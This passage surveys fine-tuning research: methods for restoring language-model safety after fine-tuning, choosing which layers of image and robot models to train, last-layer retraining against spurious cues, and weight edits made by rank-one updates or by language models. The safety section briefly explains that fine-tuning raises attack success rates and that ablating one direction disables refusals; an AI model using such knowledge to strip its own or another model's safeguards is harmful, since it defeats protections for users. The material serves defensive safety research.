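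They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately for reasoning, medical advice, programming and the use of software tools, three times each with different random seeds. They trained with LoRA, whose correction to a matrix W is a product BA of two narrow matrices. Mixing the result with the original gives

(1 − α)W + α(W + BA) = W + αBA,

so in this case interpolation simply turns down the correction. To measure safety, they sent harmful requests from two standard collections and used a classifier to identify harmful answers. The share of requests that drew one is the attack success rate.

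Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate for every model and task on the first collection. Mixing often brought the rate back near the original assistant's, while task performance stayed about the same or improved. Dropout and weight decay, two common ways to limit overfitting, helped only slightly. As α changed, safety and task performance traded off smoothly, without the sudden drop that Gemma-3 showed as its weights moved back toward their pre-trained values. Mixing also restored most of the instruction following that LLaMA-3 had lost, especially after training for reasoning and medical advice.

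The method reduced the loss of safety in models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, but size did not predict how much safety a model lost in fine-tuning. Smaller Qwen models lost more than larger ones, while the larger Gemma model lost more than the smaller one. Farn and colleagues only fine-tuned models on harmless data and only tested them with direct requests, so their results don't show whether mixing would protect against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) or repair a model that someone had deliberately trained to be harmful.

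A stronger repair uses subtraction. Several methods fine-tune a copy of the safe assistant on harmful data, giving weights θ_h, and add the difference between the safe and harmful weights to the task-tuned model:

θ = θ1 + λ(θ0 − θ_h).

This is the same as subtracting a task vector for harmful behaviour. It can make a model safer than mixing with θ0 can, but the strength λ is hard to choose. *TRACE* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with RESTA, a method of this kind, in a setting where a company lets customers fine-tune its model and applies the same repair to every copy. Raising λ lifted the safety rate of a copy trained on harmful data from 10.5% to 74.4%, but lowered the task accuracy of a copy trained on conversation summaries from 50.4% to 6.3%.

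*TRACE* instead proposes learning a safety patch, which needs no search for λ. The patch reached a safety rate of 99.7% with task accuracy still at 50.4%. The comparison uses only two customers, so these figures may not carry over to others. A single λ is more likely to fail for other customers too, because a model trained to be harmful needs a large correction and a harmless one needs almost none.

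Other papers also try to avoid using one fixed strength for the whole model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers. *SafeGene* (2026) builds a reusable safety correction from the differences between safe and degraded models, then adjusts its coefficients for each new model in the same family. In *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), one set of networks learns to convert unsafe LoRA corrections into safer ones, and another network learns how far to move from the converted weights towards a safe reference. The training balances distances between weights, which is only a proxy for balancing safety and usefulness. A model whose weights are close to a safe model's can still behave differently, as Gemma's fall on ToxiGen at α = 0.9 showed.

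*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) uses a more targeted method. Earlier research had found that removing a single direction from the matrices that write into a model's running representation could disable its refusals. The 2026 method does the reverse, without training. It takes the refusal direction from the original assistant and writes it into some of the fine-tuned model's matrices. The change is chosen by checking that the model refuses more harmful requests and still performs well on harmless ones. Every method here needs the check on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

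## Which layer of an image model should be fine-tuned?

The best layer to fine-tune in an image model depends on how the new data differ from the old. Lee and colleagues found that tuning early layers works best when the images look different, middle layers when the classes contain new kinds of object, and the last layer when the link between features and labels has changed. Researchers had usually trained only the last layer or the last few, to reuse the features that earlier layers had learned.

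Surgical fine-tuning trains a chosen set of layers and freezes the rest. In most of the paper's experiments, the set is one block of neighbouring layers.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

An input-level shift changes how a picture looks but not what it shows. CIFAR-10-C, for example, consists of CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur, snow and other corruptions. In a feature-level shift, the classes keep their names but contain different things. In Entity-30, the vegetable class contains different vegetables in the new data than in the original data.

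An output-level shift changes which label goes with which features. In CIFAR-Flip, every label y becomes 9 − y, so pictures from class 0 are now labelled 9. Lee and colleagues also count misleading correlations as output-level shifts. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, hair colour is correlated with gender in the original data but not in the new data, so a classifier has to stop using gender to predict hair colour.

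For each shift, they trained a ResNet on plenty of original data and then fine-tuned it on a small set of new pictures: 1,000 for CIFAR-10-C, 1,500 for Entity-30 and 400 for CelebA. They trained one block at a time and used held-out pictures to pick the best. These are the accuracies on the new data, in per cent:

| Dataset | Shift | All layers trained | Best single part trained | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
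| CIFAR-10-C | input | 79.9 | 82.8 | first block |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted ImageNet) | input | 50.7 | 51.6 | first block |
| Living-17 (animals) | feature | 92.8 | 93.2 | a middle block |
| Entity-30 | feature | 79.3 | 81.2 | a middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip | output | 85.9 | 93.8 | last layer |
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | output | 88.0 | 89.9 | last layer |
| CelebA | output | 82.2 | 86.2 | last layer |

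Fine-tuning only the right block beat fine-tuning the whole model on all seven datasets, by 0.4 to 7.9 points. But fine-tuning at all usually matters more than choosing the right block. On CIFAR-10-C, the model scored 52.6% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the whole model added 27.3 points, and fine-tuning only the right block instead added 2.9 more.

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that each shift changes only one step between image and label. Noise disturbs small local patterns, but if the first layers compensate for it, the later layers receive much the same features as before. When labels are swapped, the features are still useful and only the final mapping to labels is wrong.

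They tested this idea by damaging a ResNet-26 in a known place. They added noise to the weights of one part, then trained each part in turn on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, with these accuracies:

| Part trained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
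| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Training the damaged part always restored accuracy to about 92%. But training block 3 repaired the last layer's damage just as well as training the last layer itself. Restoring accuracy by training one layer therefore doesn't prove that the fault was in that layer.

### Medical and satellite images

Real shifts don't always fit one category. Lee and colleagues tested two such shifts with CLIP. Camelyon17 contains medical images from hospitals with different equipment and image processing. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, and the new images come from Africa. They fine-tuned on only 100 images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW, where each class had one image.

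They ran the tests with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The model is ViT-B/16 except in the last column:

| Part trained | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
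| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

With SGD, fine-tuning the embedding layer, which turns squares of the picture into vectors, worked best for Camelyon17. This makes sense if the hospitals differ mainly in lighting, an input-level shift. For FMoW, fine-tuning the last three blocks worked best. Lee and colleagues compare that shift to a feature-level one, because the shape and spacing of buildings differ between regions. The FMoW result matches this explanation less closely, since middle blocks worked best for feature-level shifts elsewhere and this test didn't include any.

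AdamW removes most of the advantage on Camelyon17. When Lee and colleagues also used it to train on the original hospitals, the model got 96.2% on the new hospital before any fine-tuning, more than the best SGD model got after fine-tuning. The training procedure therefore mattered more than the choice of layer. In ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning did slightly better than every partial option.

The exception is ViT-B/16 on FMoW, where full fine-tuning with AdamW was unstable and lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%. Training only the last three blocks raised it to 46.1%. Freezing layers can therefore still help when full fine-tuning is unstable.

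### Adapting to a shift without labels

A deployed model may receive corrupted images before anyone has labelled them. MEMO, a method for this situation, makes 32 altered copies of each image and averages the model's predictions for them. It then takes one or two training steps to lower the entropy of that average, which pushes the model towards giving the same confident answer for every copy.

Lee and colleagues either reset the weights after each picture or let the changes build up. They used a ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C and a small transformer for ImageNet-C, with these accuracies:

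| Part trained | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | – | 46.5 | – |
| All | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Keeping the weight updates destroyed the ImageNet-C model's accuracy when all layers were tuned, but improved it when only the first block was. Without labels to correct it, a model can lower the entropy of its predictions by becoming more confident in wrong answers, and each bad update makes the next one worse. Freezing the later layers limits the damage.

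The 1.8% may overstate the danger, however, because Lee and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for ImageNet-C. They took it from the original MEMO experiments, and a smaller one might have avoided the collapse. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) compared several objectives that need no labels and reported that the best set of layers to train depends on the objective as well as the shift.

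### Why training one layer can beat training all of them

Lee and colleagues analysed a network with two layers,

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx),

where B is the first layer, v the last and φ a simple nonlinearity such as relu. Suppose the new inputs are the old ones multiplied by an invertible matrix A. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing v may not be enough. If A reverses the sign of every input and all the hidden units used to be positive, relu now sets every unit to zero, and no choice of v can recover the answer.

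Suppose the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs are t times the old ones. Replacing v with tv solves this. Changing B may not be enough, because if t = −1 and every weight in v is positive, no choice of B can make the output negative.

These cases show why the wrong layer can fail, but training both layers could handle either of them. For full fine-tuning to do worse, the new data must be scarce. A small example without a nonlinearity shows what happens. A network with one hidden unit computes

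v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃),

with v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0). The correct output is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃. The network gets everything right on the old data, where x₃ was always zero. The new data also use x₃, but the few examples available for fine-tuning involve only x₁ and x₃, never x₂.

Training the first layer alone changes b to (1, 1, 2), which is correct for all inputs. The gradient for b₂ is zero because x₂ is zero in every example, so b₂ keeps its old value.

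Full fine-tuning also leaves b₂ at 1, but it changes v. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² − b₂² − b₃² constant, here at −1. Fitting the examples requires vb₁ = 1 and vb₃ = 2, and these conditions give v⁴ = 5, or v ≈ 1.50. The network learns the new direction but partly forgets an old one, because it now multiplies x₂ by 1.50 instead of 1.

Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. First-layer training reaches zero loss on the new data with high probability, while the loss of full fine-tuning stays above zero throughout training. The proof makes strong assumptions:

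- The network has two linear layers and, for the failure of full fine-tuning, one hidden unit.
- Training on the old data has brought the loss there to zero, and the same rule links inputs to outputs in the old and new data.
- Half of the new inputs come from the old data. The other half lie in new directions at right angles to all the old ones.
- The number of examples n is larger than 10d ln(2/δ), where d is the number of new directions and δ the allowed chance of failure, but smaller than the number of old directions.

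With five new directions and δ = 0.05, n must be at least 185, and the old data must vary in more than 185 directions. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur or how large the extra loss is.

The argument also needs some old directions to be missing from the new examples, which becomes less likely as data accumulate. This fits the experiments on CIFAR-10-C. Training the first block helped with as little as one picture per class, and its lead over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of pictures grew. (Other researchers have trained a single layer on just one example.)

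### Can a program choose the layer?

Comparing blocks by trial takes a training run for each block, plus labelled pictures to judge the results. Lee and colleagues tried two shortcuts that use gradients. The first, Auto-RGN, computes the relative gradient norm for each set of weights,

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖,

where g is the gradient and θ the weights. A high value means that the loss is sensitive to small proportional changes in those weights. At every pass through the data, Auto-RGN scales these values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate by them, so layers with small values hardly move.

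Auto-SNR instead uses each layer's signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when different images push the layer's weights in the same direction. It freezes every layer whose ratio falls below a threshold.

Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets. Its average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 79.8% for full fine-tuning and 82.7% for the best single block, so it achieved about 30% of the gain from tuning the best block. Auto-SNR did worse than full fine-tuning on average. It got only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, possibly because it froze the last layer, which had to change.

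Gradients are a limited guide to the best layer because they measure how fast the training loss falls for a tiny step from the current weights, not accuracy on unseen pictures after many steps. A layer with a large gradient may overfit faster. Auto-RGN also trains most layers more slowly instead of freezing them, so it loses some of the protection of freezing.

*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports a more demanding test, which divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers and retrained every set of three groups. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that gradients on misclassified images identify the right layers to retrain. The set chosen by those gradients ranked 11th of the 35 sets, and a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time.

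The gradients still gave some information about which layers to retrain. Retraining sets that included the top-ranked group corrected a net 6.2 errors on average, while retraining sets without it added a net 1.4. Retraining the lowest-ranked groups was reliably a bad choice and caused up to 20 extra errors. In this network, gradients were better for ruling layers out than for finding the best ones. The result covers only one network and one dataset, but few other claims about layer selection have been tested against every alternative.

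Choosing layers by their gradients can also be unstable. *AdaBet* (2025) reports that the layers selected using Fisher information, a related measure, changed with the batch of data and the random seed. For an engineer with a few hundred labelled pictures, fine-tuning each block separately and comparing the results on held-out examples is still more dependable.

### Retraining the last layer to remove a misleading cue

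Some research on output-level shifts studies spurious features, which go with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. Classifiers often learn to use these features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining the last layer can remove much of this dependence.

In the main test, Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The two matching groups contain 3,498 and 1,057 pictures, while the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56. A model can therefore have high average accuracy and still do badly on the mismatched groups, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups.

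The method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on the unbalanced data as usual.
2. Collect a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on the balanced set, with all the other layers frozen.

The last step is logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated it on ten random balanced samples and averaged the resulting weights.

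Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, which trains the entire network with extra weight on the groups it does worst on, got 91.4%. On CelebA, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. But with the groups weighted as in the training set, accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue when it usually matches the bird.

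Retraining one layer works here because the network has already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on data in which every bird had a matching background. Its accuracy was 38.4% in the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey got 95.5%. The first network's features for recognising birds were therefore almost as good as they could be, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

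### When the last layer is not enough

A new last layer can only recombine features that the earlier layers provide. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the correct answer in training, the network never learned to recognise the vehicles well, and retraining the last layer could not fix this. When the digit matched in 99% of cases, the network did learn the vehicle features, and retraining the last layer worked.

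Reliance on texture is harder to correct than reliance on background. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures without natural textures raised this to 34.0%, while training an entire network on such pictures gave 81.4%. Both methods lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

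Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, questioned whether retraining the last layer removes the cue even when accuracy improves. In the photographs of skin lesions they used, nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

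Le and colleagues then examined which parts of the picture activated individual units. Some units responded only to the patch, and the new last layer did not use them. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The last layer can raise or lower the weight of such a unit, but it cannot separate the two responses.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that maps of this kind can be inaccurate, but their accuracy figures provide further evidence. Before retraining, the model did about equally well on malignant lesions with and without an artificially added patch (65.0% and 64.4%). Afterwards, it classified 98.6% correctly with a patch and 85.8% without, which suggests that the patch still influenced its answers.

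Balanced data may matter more than the choice of layer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance between groups in both stages of training. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original data. Last-layer retraining also gave worst-group accuracy similar to training the entire network with the same balance.

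Lee and colleagues' results on Waterbirds agree with this. With the same 400 balanced pictures, full fine-tuning scored 88.0% and fine-tuning the best single part scored 89.9%. Both procedures used pictures on which the misleading cue gives the wrong answer. The earlier experiment, in which fine-tuning left a network dependent on a coloured box, had no such pictures. Retraining only the last layer is useful mainly because it takes little compute and needs few balanced examples.

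In CLIP, another option close to the output is the matrix at the end of the image encoder, which projects image features into the space shared with text. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) describes ProLIP, which trains only this matrix and penalizes its distance from the original, with a weaker penalty when there are more examples. As in PAINT, the text vectors serve as the final layer, so the model keeps its open vocabulary.

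Across 11 datasets, a CLIP ResNet-50 averaged 58.9% accuracy without training, 64.2% after ProLIP training with one picture per class, and 76.5% with 16. Training an ordinary new last layer gave only 36.1% with one picture per class, because that layer started without the information in the class names. ProLIP takes about two seconds to train on stored features. Like any method that trains only the end of a network, it can use only the information that the earlier layers have kept.

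### Newer vision transformers

That condition often fails when the new pictures look very different from the old ones. Researchers can check it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's output while the network stays frozen. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that in pretrained vision transformers, features from the final layers degrade more under distribution shift than features from the middle layers. An engineer who retrains only the last layer is then using some of the least suitable features in the network.

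Fine-tuning can change which layers hold the most useful information. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), the middle layers of a pretrained ViT-B had an advantage on shifted images, but after full fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. A probe of the original model therefore shows where useful information is before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which layer would improve most with training.

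Tests on newer models confirm that training only the end of the network is often not enough. *AdapterTune* (2026) compared training only the final classifier with adding small trainable modules throughout a frozen transformer. Adding modules did better in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6 to 50.8 points, with the largest gap on images of house numbers. It also did better than full fine-tuning in 10 of the 15, but every method used the same training settings, which may have suited full fine-tuning poorly.

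*On the performance of pre-trained vision transformers for supernova spectral classification* (2026) tests a much larger shift, from photographs to measurements of starlight. Training the last four layers of two standard vision transformers improved their results modestly, and training all the layers improved them much more. In a third model, Swin, which has a different design, training the last four layers worked almost as well as training the full network, with scores of 0.86 and 0.87. The paper did not test training only the early layers, which Lee and colleagues' results would suggest for such a large change in the input.

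Broader training also works better for demanding new tasks. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) fine-tunes a large image-generating transformer for tasks such as estimating depth and outlining objects. On every task except image editing, training only the last few blocks did worse, and training the whole transformer was best or second best. These tasks require a new kind of output, whereas surgical fine-tuning was designed for a familiar task on changed data.

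An engineer can also train one kind of weight in every layer. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) studies training only the weights that rescale a transformer's features. It also compares the shift in the labelled training sample with the shift in the new data as a whole. The comparison matters for any method that uses a few dozen pictures, because such a small sample may not reflect how the new data differs from the old.

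### Models that combine vision with language and action

A model with separate parts for seeing and for language makes the choice of where to train more natural. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, studied five models that control robots. Each takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They fine-tuned one region at a time, such as the vision encoder or the language model, and measured how far its weights moved,

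ρ = ‖θ1 − θ0‖ / ‖θ0‖.

Changes in lighting and colour required the largest weight changes in the vision encoder, while reworded instructions required them in the language model. New objects required them in both the vision encoder and the part that produces the robot's movements. This pattern held in all five models and on two sets of simulated tasks. The size of the weight change is only a rough measure of how much a region needs to change, because a large region may change to compensate for errors elsewhere. However, regions that changed more also tended to restore more of the robot's success.

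Training only the most affected region was still a poor strategy when several things changed at once. Syed and colleagues combined all their shifts and compared methods that train low-rank corrections, with about the same number of trainable weights in the last three rows:

| Method | Success, OpenVLA-OFT | Success, π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.6% | 76.8% |
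| Most affected region only | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Corrections spread evenly | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| Corrections shared out by estimated need | 73.4% | 76.3% |

The last method estimates how much training each region needs from ten unlabelled observations, using gradients and changes in the features. It nearly matched full fine-tuning, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 42.8% and 44.2%. Automatic selection worked much better here than in Pasichnyk's ResNet-18. One likely reason is that it distinguished between a few large regions with different functions and gave each a share of the training instead of making an all-or-nothing choice.

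On a real robot arm, the method trained 0.04% of the model's weights and succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts with reworded instructions, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning and 7 for evenly spread corrections of about the same size. It did better than full fine-tuning in five new scenes without further training, succeeding in 11 to 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 to 11. But all methods stopped after ten passes through the data, and full fine-tuning might have done better if stopped earlier. When clutter partly hid the target object, the estimated need for correction was spread over many vision layers, and no way of distributing the corrections had a clear advantage.

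A vision-language model can also fail because of its language layers. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-weight Qwen model had to count the legs of an ostrich in a picture edited to show three. Fine-tuning on such pictures raised accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only the fine-tuned middle language layers into the original model gave 24.3%, and the largest gains came from the final layers. The experiment copied layers instead of training them separately, so it does not show what training the middle layers alone would achieve.

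## Can one layer be repaired from a handful of examples?

Training a layer on a single example often fails, but one can sometimes compute better weights for that layer directly. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, repaired an image classifier this way with one doctored photograph. Their method also uses a second version of the picture that the network handles correctly. This version shows what the layer should have produced, whereas a class label gives only the right answer for the picture.

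### A layer as a memory

Santurkar and colleagues treat a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. David Bau and colleagues had earlier used this idea to replace domes with trees in generated images. At each position in a picture, the layer receives one vector, the key, and returns another, the value. In a linear layer with weights W, the value is v = Wk. Suppose snow on a road gives the key k*, and later layers misread the resulting value. The repair is to find new weights W′ that return v*, the value for ordinary road:

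W′k* = v*.

Many matrices satisfy this equation, and most of them also change the values of other keys. A rank-one update can limit that damage. Let r = v* − Wk* be the correction that the old value needs. For any vector a that is not at right angles to k*, the weights

W′ = W + r aᵀ / (aᵀk*)

give the right value for k*. For another key k, the update adds r multiplied by aᵀk / aᵀk*, so a good choice of a makes this factor small for the keys that the layer usually receives. If C = Σ k_d k_dᵀ is a sum over a large sample of such keys, the total squared disturbance is

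‖r‖² · aᵀCa / (aᵀk*)²,

which is smallest when a = C⁻¹k*.

For example, let k* = (1, 1), and let C be diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so that most ordinary keys lie along the first axis. Then C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1). The common key (1, 0) receives 10% of the correction and the rarer key (0, 1) receives 90%. With a = k*, both would receive 50%.

Real layers are harder to edit, because they include nonlinear steps and because snow covers many positions with slightly different keys. Santurkar and colleagues therefore fix only the row vector of the update, (C⁻¹d)ᵀ, where d is the main direction of the snow keys. They find the column vector Λ by gradient descent:

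min_Λ Σ ‖v*_ij − f(k*_ij; W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ)‖,

where f is the layer and the sum runs over positions (i, j). The edit thus involves some training, but it changes the layer along only one input direction, and its target is a set of internal features instead of a class label. ROME, a method for changing facts in language models, uses the same kind of update.

### From a snowy road to new weights

The snow experiment used VGG16, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The procedure was:

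1. Take a picture of a police van and mark the road by hand.
2. Make a copy with a snow texture in place of the road.
3. Run the snowy copy through the network and record the vectors entering the last convolutional layer. These are the keys.
4. Run the original picture through the network and record the vectors leaving that layer. These are the values.
5. Optimise Λ for 20,000 steps, which takes about a minute, and add the update to the layer's weights.

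The sum covers the whole picture, not just the road. The two pictures are the same away from the road, so those positions constrain the layer to keep its old behaviour.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on roughly 130 real photographs they had collected of seven other classes on snowy roads, such as fire trucks and school buses. The edit lowered the error rate across several of these classes. Fine-tuning on the same snowy picture, with the label "police van", did not help, whether they trained only the same layer or also every layer after it. A likely reason is that the label doesn't identify the cause of the error. The network can lower its loss on that picture by favouring "police van" in general, which doesn't help it recognise a fire truck in the snow.

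The edit only slightly reduced accuracy on other pictures containing snow, including some from classes such as skis, where snow is a useful clue. On 246 such pictures from the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications.

Santurkar and colleagues used more data for the repair than the one photograph. They computed C from a whole test set of unlabelled pictures, and chose the layer and step size using a larger set of artificial examples.

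### Making CLIP ignore a written word

The second repair dealt with typographic attacks on CLIP. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects, such as a mug and a vase, with the word "iPod" handwritten on an attached note. They edited the last layer they considered in CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder so that the features of the word mapped to those of a blank patch. One example was enough for this repair, either a photograph of a teapot with the note or a picture of a can opener with the word typed on it.

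Both versions of the edit corrected every error the notes had caused, without substantially lowering accuracy on clean pictures. Fine-tuning one layer corrected only some of the errors. Fine-tuning that layer and the later ones corrected most of them, but the model then associated the word "iPod" with teapots, the class of the training example, and became much worse at recognising real iPods.

The test covered only one word and six objects. PAINT's repair of the same weakness used many different words in training and in testing, so it is better evidence of a general correction.

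### Does the edit carry over to other classes?

To test many more edits, Santurkar and colleagues generated the examples automatically. One program found a concept, such as wheels or grass, in existing pictures, and another gave it a new texture, such as wood or snow. They edited VGG and ResNet classifiers using pictures from one class, then measured

errors corrected = (N_before − N_after) / N_before

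on other pictures that the networks had classified correctly before the change of texture. If a new texture causes 50 errors and an edit reduces them to 35, the edit has corrected 30%. A negative score means that it has added errors.

With three examples, edits often corrected more than 20% of the errors in classes that the examples did not include. The edits also worked on new versions of the texture, such as a different kind of wood. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class it was trained on but usually added errors in the others. Both methods were allowed to lose at most 0.25 percentage points of overall accuracy.

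The comparison slightly favors the edit, because it uses the original picture as well as the altered one. But the extra targets from the original picture do not explain the whole advantage. When Santurkar and colleagues kept these targets but allowed any change to the layer's weights, instead of only a rank-one change, the edits worked much worse. The rank-one restriction apparently prevents the layer from overfitting to a few pictures.

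Edits worked better in later layers, although Lee and colleagues found that early layers were the best to train for changes in appearance such as noise or blur. Those changes affect the whole picture, while the edits had to target one object or surface, which later layers probably represent more distinctly.

The artificial tests favour editing in one respect, because Santurkar and colleagues excluded cases where the altered concept was essential to the class, such as altering dogs when the task is to tell breeds apart. An engineer has to make the same judgement before editing a network to treat snow as road.

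### Weight changes written by a language model

Santurkar and colleagues' method always makes the same kind of change, and a person has to choose the concept. In weight-space programming, by contrast, a language model inspects a network, works out what is wrong and writes the new weights itself, without gradient descent. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026.

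When asked to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights and raised its score on a set of 500 problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. In most of the original failures, the model repeated itself endlessly. Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the model's running representation shifts in a consistent direction when it starts repeating itself. Astra edited two layers to push the representation in the opposite direction, and the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

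The edit removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had. Astra could not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in this way. Barry found that much of Astra's eight-hour search was unnecessary. Once the form of the edit was known, linear programming, a standard way to optimise under linear constraints, did the same job in a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

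Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, tested the approach by having five language models edit image classifiers. The classifiers were ResNets and a vision transformer, used with four datasets. Each language model had to move a concept (such as a bird species) to another class, stop the classifier from confusing two classes, or correct its errors on sketches of one class.

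An editor received five or eight pictures with the desired labels, and 64 others whose predictions had to stay the same. It never saw the pictures themselves, only how the network responded to them. It could run the network 20 times, read weights 30 times and make eight edits to any part of the network. Ropinski and Kranz then scored the result on new pictures:

net score = success − side effects.

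Success is the share of target pictures whose predictions the edit corrects or changes as requested. Side effects are the share of other pictures whose predictions the edit changes or, in the two repair tasks, changes from correct to wrong.

The choice of layer varied little across more than 2,600 edits. In the main experiments, Astra changed the final layer in 291 of 292 cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 296 of 308. Opus's changes to that layer were almost always rank-one. The results depended on which model made the edits. On the eight settings all three shared, Opus averaged 0.68, while two smaller models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, averaged 0.45 and 0.30.

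### A final-layer edit in small numbers

Ropinski and Kranz describe one of Opus's most common edits as

W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ,

where e_t and e_y select the rows of the new class t and the old class y, and d marks the features that are much stronger in the concept to be moved than in other pictures. The edit adds βd to the weights of the new class and subtracts it from those of the old one. The step size is

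β = (m + 1) / (2μᵀd),

where μ is the average feature vector of the concept and m is the old class's average lead in score. This makes the new class win by one point on average.

In this invented example, a network has three features, and an engineer wants to reclassify one species from "landbird" to "waterbird". The landbird weights are (1, 1, 0) and the waterbird weights are (0.5, 0, 1). The species has average features (1, 2, 0.5), so "landbird" scores 3 and "waterbird" scores 1. The second feature is distinctive, so d = (0, 1, 0) and β = (2 + 1)/(2 × 2) = 0.75. The new weights are (1, 0.25, 0) for "landbird" and (0.5, 0.75, 1) for "waterbird".

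| Picture | Features | Landbird score | Waterbird score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species to be moved | (1, 2, 0.5) | 3 → 1.5 | 1 → 2.5 | moves as requested |
| Another landbird | (2, 0.2, 0.5) | 2.2 → 2.05 | 1.5 → 1.65 | stays a landbird |
| A landbird that resembles the species | (2, 1.2, 0.5) | 3.2 → 2.3 | 1.5 → 2.4 | becomes an error |

The effect on the third bird is unintended and occurs because the second feature also responds to a different species. A smaller β would avoid this but might not move all the pictures of the intended species.

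### Training a network to be easy to edit

Ropinski and Kranz try to prevent such side effects before anyone requests an edit. In their method, Edit-Ready Training, each training step simulates a few final-layer edits like the one above. The loss is

L = L_classification + λ_e L_moved + λ_l L_unchanged.

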